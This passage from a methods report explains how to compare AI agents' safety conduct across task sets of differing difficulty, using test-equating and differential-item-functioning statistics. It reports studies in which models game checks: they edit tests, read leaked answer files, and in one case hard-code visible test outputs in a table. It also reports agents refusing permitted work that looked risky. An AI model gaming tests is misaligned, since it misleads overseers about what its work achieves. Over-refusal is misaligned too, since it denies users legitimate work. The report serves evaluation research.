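Group B did ten percentage points better on the shared questions but only five points better on its whole test, so its test was probably the harder one. Kolen warns that this reasoning is greatly simplified and that a full analysis could reach the opposite conclusion. Adjusting scores for such differences in difficulty is called equating. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, calls this design "nonequivalent groups with anchor test", where the shared questions are the anchor.

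The anchor has to resemble the full tests in content. Kolen illustrates this with two groups that are equally good overall but have different strengths. Group A gets 70% of one type of question right and 80% of another, and Group B does the reverse, so both average 75% on a test with equal numbers of each type. But if three-quarters of the anchor questions are of the first type, Group A scores 72.5% on them and Group B scores 77.5%. The same error could occur when comparing agents. If one model mostly reads leaked files and another mostly edits tests, an anchor full of tasks with leaked files will make the first model look worse than it is overall.

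Equating is also limited for capability-matched sets because it corrects for differences in difficulty but not in content. Schools often give children questions suited to their grade and report all the results on one scale, which Kolen calls vertical scaling. The scale is useful for following a child's progress, but scores from different grades aren't interchangeable because the tests cover different things. A capability-matched comparison similarly gives each model tasks suited to its capability.

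A small anchor may not be enough when the groups differ extremely, as two models several years apart in ability do. Moses, Deng and Zhang (2010), in *The Use of Two Anchors in Nonequivalent Groups With Anchor Test (NEAT)*, describe a recurring concern that equating with one anchor is biased when the groups differ extremely or when the anchor only weakly measures what the tests measure.

Evaluators can often use the most direct method, which is to give every model both tests. This is harder in schools, where students get tired, learn from the first test and have limited time. An agent usually starts each run afresh, so the main obstacle is the cost of the extra runs. But some environments keep traces of earlier runs, as when agents in AISI's cyber ranges left usable material for later ones.

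### Shortcuts that attract one model more than another

Testing researchers also ask whether a single question works differently for two groups. *DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) distinguishes impact, a difference between the groups as a whole, from differential item functioning, a difference between people who are otherwise comparable. An item is normally considered free of differential item functioning if the chance of a correct answer depends on ability in the same way in every group (Zwick, 1989, *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning*).

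Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, test for this with a series of two-by-two tables. The analyst first sorts people into levels, usually by total score. At each level, a table counts right and wrong answers in the two groups. The procedure then combines the tables into one odds ratio:

Σ(*A* × *D* / *T*) ÷ Σ(*B* × *C* / *T*)

*A* and *B* are the first group's right and wrong answers, *C* and *D* are the second group's, and *T* is the number of people at that level. A ratio near 1 means that comparable people did about equally well.

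The same calculation can compare two models' use of shortcuts, with one table per task set instead of one per score level. If each model in the running example has 1,000 runs on each set, the stronger model uses shortcuts in 8 of 200 opportunities on the easy set and 36 of 600 on the hard set. The weaker model uses them in 20 of 200 and 90 of 600, respectively. The combined odds ratio is 0.36, so on the same tasks the stronger model's odds of using an open shortcut are slightly more than a third of the weaker model's.

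To look for a shortcut that attracts one model unusually strongly, the evaluator would make a separate calculation for each kind of shortcut. *A Mantel-Haenszel Procedure in Test Equating* (Michaelides) uses the method to find shared exam questions that function differently in the two groups. A test developer may drop such a question from the anchor, but an evaluator studying safety should usually keep the task and report the difference, since the comparison is partly meant to discover whether a model has a particular weakness for one kind of shortcut.

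These methods are hard to apply to language models. Holland and Thayer's groups contain many people, but in a comparison of two models, each group is a single model run many times. It is also less clear how to match models by ability. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) rejects the standard analysis for comparing translated benchmarks because the language itself changes how well models perform, which leaves no clear ability on which to match. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, calls the search for differential item functioning across model families "nascent" and finds that researchers have hardly used item response theory to put results from different questions on one scale.

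### A procedure for comparing two models

A comparison should run both models on the same tasks at several levels of difficulty, from tasks the weaker model can usually do honestly to tasks on which the stronger model often fails, because a single average can hide opposite trends. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to Qwen3 models of different sizes and grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. The larger models' errors were more consistent across attempts on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The study measured errors, not cheating, but the effect of model size on cheating could also depend on difficulty in this way.

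In *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026) gave 44 versions of six model families the same 20 simple programming tasks under three levels of pressure, for 2,640 runs. In every task, four tests matched the instructions and a fifth contradicted them, so no honest program could pass them all. Kimi's six versions cheated in 78% to 95% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 cheated in 80%, and the next Claude model, Opus 5, in 1.7%. Task content can't explain that drop because both models got the same tasks, and programming skill can't explain it because nearly all the programs passed the four valid tests whether or not the model cheated.

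The model version explained 44% of the variation in cheating, and task and pressure together explained 5%. The study can't show how much the tasks would matter in a comparison between one-hour and eight-hour jobs, because all 20 of its tasks were short, had the same kind of shortcut and offered no honest way to pass.

To compare both models on the same mix of shortcuts, the evaluator can calculate each model's use rate for each kind of shortcut, then take a weighted average using the same weights for both models. Demographers call this direct standardisation. The weights should reflect the mix of shortcuts in the work the comparison is about. If nobody knows that mix, the evaluator can publish the result under several different mixes.

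**The analysis should let the difference between the models vary with the kind of shortcut.** In a regression, this means adding an interaction between model and shortcut. Without it, the analysis assumes that a model twice as likely as another to open an answer file is also about twice as likely to edit a test. The TextArena results for Claude and Gemini contradict that assumption. The difference can also depend on difficulty. Thaman observed o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero trying to change a task's constraints, especially in the harder versions, while GPT-4o's exploits mostly involved leaked information or loosely checked output. If there are too few runs to estimate each combination, the evaluator should say so and avoid a single overall ranking.

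Repeated runs of one task add less information than runs of new tasks. With *m* runs per task and a correlation of ρ between runs of the same task, the effective number of runs is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ. For 100 tasks with ten runs each and a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 runs provide about as much information as 270 independent ones. The simplest way to cluster the errors by task is to resample whole tasks, with all their runs, when calculating the margin of error.

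When a study estimates a trend across models, the models are clusters too. Ozer and colleagues estimate that the odds of cheating were multiplied by 0.29 for each year later a model was released. Treating every run as independent puts this estimate about 12 standard errors from no effect. When the researchers resampled whole model versions, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.07 to 0.72, which means the estimate is only about two standard errors from no effect.

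*AURA-Eval* (2026) compares situations in which an agent can fulfil a request safely with situations in which it can't. Frontier models acted unsafely in 5.4% to 7.4% of the cases with a safe route and 26.8% to 40.0% of those without one. All 20 models acted unsafely more often when there was no safe route, and this was also true in the 408 closely matched pairs. The confidence intervals were clustered by seed so that related cases didn't count as independent evidence. If one frontier model were tested mostly on cases with a safe route and another mostly on cases without one, their rates of unsafe action could therefore differ several-fold even if the models were equally safe.

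**Without common tasks, an evaluator can still give a range.** In the example, an evaluator might have only the original figures, 2.0% for the weaker model on the easy set and 3.6% for the stronger model on the hard set. The stronger model's rate on the easy set is unknown. If models act unsafely only by using shortcuts, that rate is between 0% and 20%, because 20% of the easy tasks have a shortcut. The difference due to the model on that set is then between −2.0 and +18.0 percentage points, so the stronger model could be either safer or less safe than the weaker one.

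The range narrows if we assume that the stronger model uses shortcuts no more often on easy tasks than on hard ones. Its use rate on the easy set is then at most 6%, and its unsafe-action rate is at most 1.2%. Under this assumption, the difference is between −2.0 and −0.8 points, so the stronger model behaves better. The true difference of −1.2 points is within that range.

The conclusion now depends on the assumption, which is plausible but not certain. Models hacked more as the games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* got harder, but Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on impossible versions of easier tasks. It helps to state how wrong the assumption would have to be to reverse the conclusion. Here, the stronger model would be worse than the weaker one only if its use rate were above 10% on the easy tasks, compared with 6% on the hard ones. A few dozen common tasks might be enough to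 rule that out. The range leaves out chance variation, which the evaluator has to add.

Ozer and colleagues tested how well results from an older version of the same model can fill the gap. Predicting a version's cheating rate from its predecessor's was wrong by 18 percentage points on average, which was not clearly better than using the average of the rest of the model family.

### When a weak model looks safe because it fails

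Giving every model the same tasks creates another problem when the tasks are hard. A weak model may give up, crash or lose track of the task before it has a chance to do anything unsafe. Its unsafe-action rate is then close to zero for reasons unrelated to its disposition, which statisticians call a floor effect.

In the running example, the weaker model has an unsafe-action rate of 9.0% on the hard set. If two-thirds of the runs in which it took a shortcut had instead broken down before it found one, the rate would have been 3.0%, lower than the stronger model's 3.6%. The evaluator would then have concluded that the weaker model was safer, even after following the recommended design of testing both models on the same tasks.

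Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, provide a way to detect such cases. They build variants of the same workflow with the same tools. In one variant the request looks routine but requires a forbidden action, and in another it looks risky but is allowed. Four of their 17 configurations show why both are needed:

| Model | Safe on routine-looking forbidden tasks | Completed risky-looking permitted tasks |
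|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 78.7% | 4.6% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 71.6% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.5% | 28.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.5% | 58.7% |

SmolLM3-3B looks safer than Granite if judged only by the forbidden tasks. But it completed hardly any of the permitted tasks and handled only 2.6% of all tasks correctly, so much of its apparent safety probably comes from being unable to do the tasks. GPT-5.5 also had a low completion rate on the permitted tasks, but it handled 65.9% of all tasks correctly, which suggests that it often refused permitted work because the work looked dangerous.

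Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, argue that a floor effect explains why several agents refused more harmful requests when the tasks needed more steps. They call this the "Complexity Paradox" and say that the agents fail at planning in a way that looks like refusal. Their own results leave some doubt about this, because all eight models refused more often in a second condition, where the researchers told the agents which tool to use at each step. If failed planning had been mistaken for refusal, that help should have reduced refusals. The explanation may still hold for the longest tasks, but the overall figures don't confirm it.

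Counting attempted violations removes part of the problem. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of complex scenarios when the environment blocked such actions, and completed one in 41% when the environment allowed them. An evaluator who counted only completed violations would have missed about half of the attempts. Counting attempts doesn't help when an agent fails before it has a chance to attempt a violation.

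Another option is to leave out runs that broke down. *LPS-Bench* (2026) divides the number of safe runs by the total of safe and unsafe runs, and excludes technical failures unless the agent had already done something unsafe. Suppose a weak model has 100 runs on hard tasks, of which 80 break down, 15 are safe and 5 are unsafe. Its unsafe-action rate is 5% of all runs but 25% of the runs left after exclusions. The 5% rate is the right one for forecasting harm, since runs also break down in real use. The 25% rate is closer to a measure of disposition, but it covers only the runs the model could manage, which may be the easier ones. If most of a model's runs at a difficulty level break down, the evaluator should report both rates and base conclusions about disposition on easier common tasks.

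Scores that mix competence and safety are harder to correct. *LiveClawBench* (Long, Du and colleagues, 2026) starts with a score for completing the task and subtracts points for each safety violation, with a minimum of zero. A score of 0.4 can belong to an agent that did 40% of the work safely or to one that finished everything and lost 0.6 for violations. The combined score is useful to someone choosing an assistant, who cares about both, but comparing the agents' conduct requires the deductions to be reported separately.

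### EvilGenie's falling trend

Gabor and colleagues ran ten models on their programming problems with the same agent harness. Reward hacking fell as Anthropic's reasoning models became more capable, but the study found no significant trend over time across all developers. Every model attempted the same problems, so differences in the available shortcuts can't explain the decline among Anthropic's models. But the better models could solve more of the problems without hacking, and the researchers say that hacking may now occur on harder tasks instead.

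The rate also fell on the ambiguous problems, where extra skill helps little because the expected answer may be arbitrary. This suggests that skill isn't the whole explanation, but there are only about nine such problems, and the trend is based on four models.

Ozer and colleagues, by contrast, found little decline in cheating over part of the same period. Their tasks had no honest solution, so greater programming skill gave a model no advantage. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, cheated in 77% of runs, and Opus 4.8, from May 2026, in 70%. Cheating almost disappeared only with Opus 5 in July. The two studies used different instructions and shared only some models, so their results don't conflict directly. Together they suggest that some of the earlier decline on Gabor and colleagues' problems came from greater skill, and that a large change in conduct came later, at least for this kind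 of shortcut.

The range of release dates can affect a comparison as much as the task set does. Across all six families, Ozer and colleagues found that later versions cheated less, but among versions released before July 2026, the later ones cheated more.

### SpecBench's smaller gaps in stronger models

*SpecBench* has 30 programs for agents to build, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the held-out tests check whether the features work together. The benchmark measures reward hacking as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate, and this gap is larger for weaker models.

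Two of its examples show how different the failures behind that number can be. In one, an agent asked to write a compiler stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, a gap of 97 points. In the other, an agent built a database whose features worked separately but not in combination. It passed all the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 points, and the researchers say that this was not deliberate reward hacking. They found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most failures were of the second kind, which weaker models had more often.

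The finding that weaker models "tend to reward hack more" is therefore mainly about the quality of their programs. It matters to anyone who relies on visible tests, but it isn't evidence that stronger models are more honest. Counting each model's deliberate exploits would be a better way to compare their honesty.

Part of the gap also comes from the software around the model. The agent that wrote the table had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program that managed the agent's attempts selected the table because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

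This measure would be especially misleading with capability-matched sets. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. An evaluator who gave stronger models longer projects could therefore turn those models' smaller gaps into larger ones through the choice of projects alone.

### Comparisons that choose tasks by success rate

A search in December 2026 found no published safety comparison that gave each model its own task set, chosen by that model's success rate, so no one has documented the confound in a particular ranking. It is still a known weakness of a design that evaluators have reasons to adopt.

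The closest case is Gui's study, which drew 20 tasks from a larger pool in which Gui had measured how much the reward varied between repeated attempts. A task that agents always pass or always fail has little variation, so selecting for variation picks tasks near the limit of what they can do. All the models attempted the same 20 tasks, which avoids the confound. Gui logged attempted shortcuts but didn't rank the models. Since Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke reward hacking, the shortcut rates can't be used as estimates for ordinary work.

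Long and colleagues label difficulty by DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success rate, counting a case as hard if the model averaged 0.3 or less over three attempts. All 17 agents attempt the same cases, but different cases may be hard for other models. Each safety case has its own list of violations for which agents lose points, and this list is close to a record of what could go wrong in the case. But only 12 of the 134 cases test safety, too few to compare the agents' conduct at each level of difficulty.

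Readers can also create the confound by comparing rates from separate reports. Gabor and colleagues found reward hacking by GPT-5 on 0.7% of unambiguous problems, and note that METR found it in 2.3% of the model's runs. They suggest that METR's tasks and environment were more complex. If the two figures had come from different models, a reader could easily have mistaken the gap for a difference in honesty, even though the lower figure represents only one problem out of 145.

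### Questions to ask of a capability-matched comparison

1. Did the models attempt any of the same tasks, with the same instructions, tools and permissions? If not, does the study give a range for the missing results and say what it assumes?
2. Did the evaluators choose the tasks by honest success, and measure conduct in separate runs?
3. How many tasks in each set have a known shortcut, and did the same kind of audit look for them in both sets?
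4. Does the study give each model's use rate for each kind of shortcut, or only a total?
5. Does it count failed attempts to cheat, and how does it treat runs that broke down?
6. How many different tasks lie behind the percentages, and do the margins of error allow for repeated runs of the same task?
7. Is the conclusion about conduct on a particular job, about disposition or about expected harm, and did the evaluators choose the tasks for that purpose?
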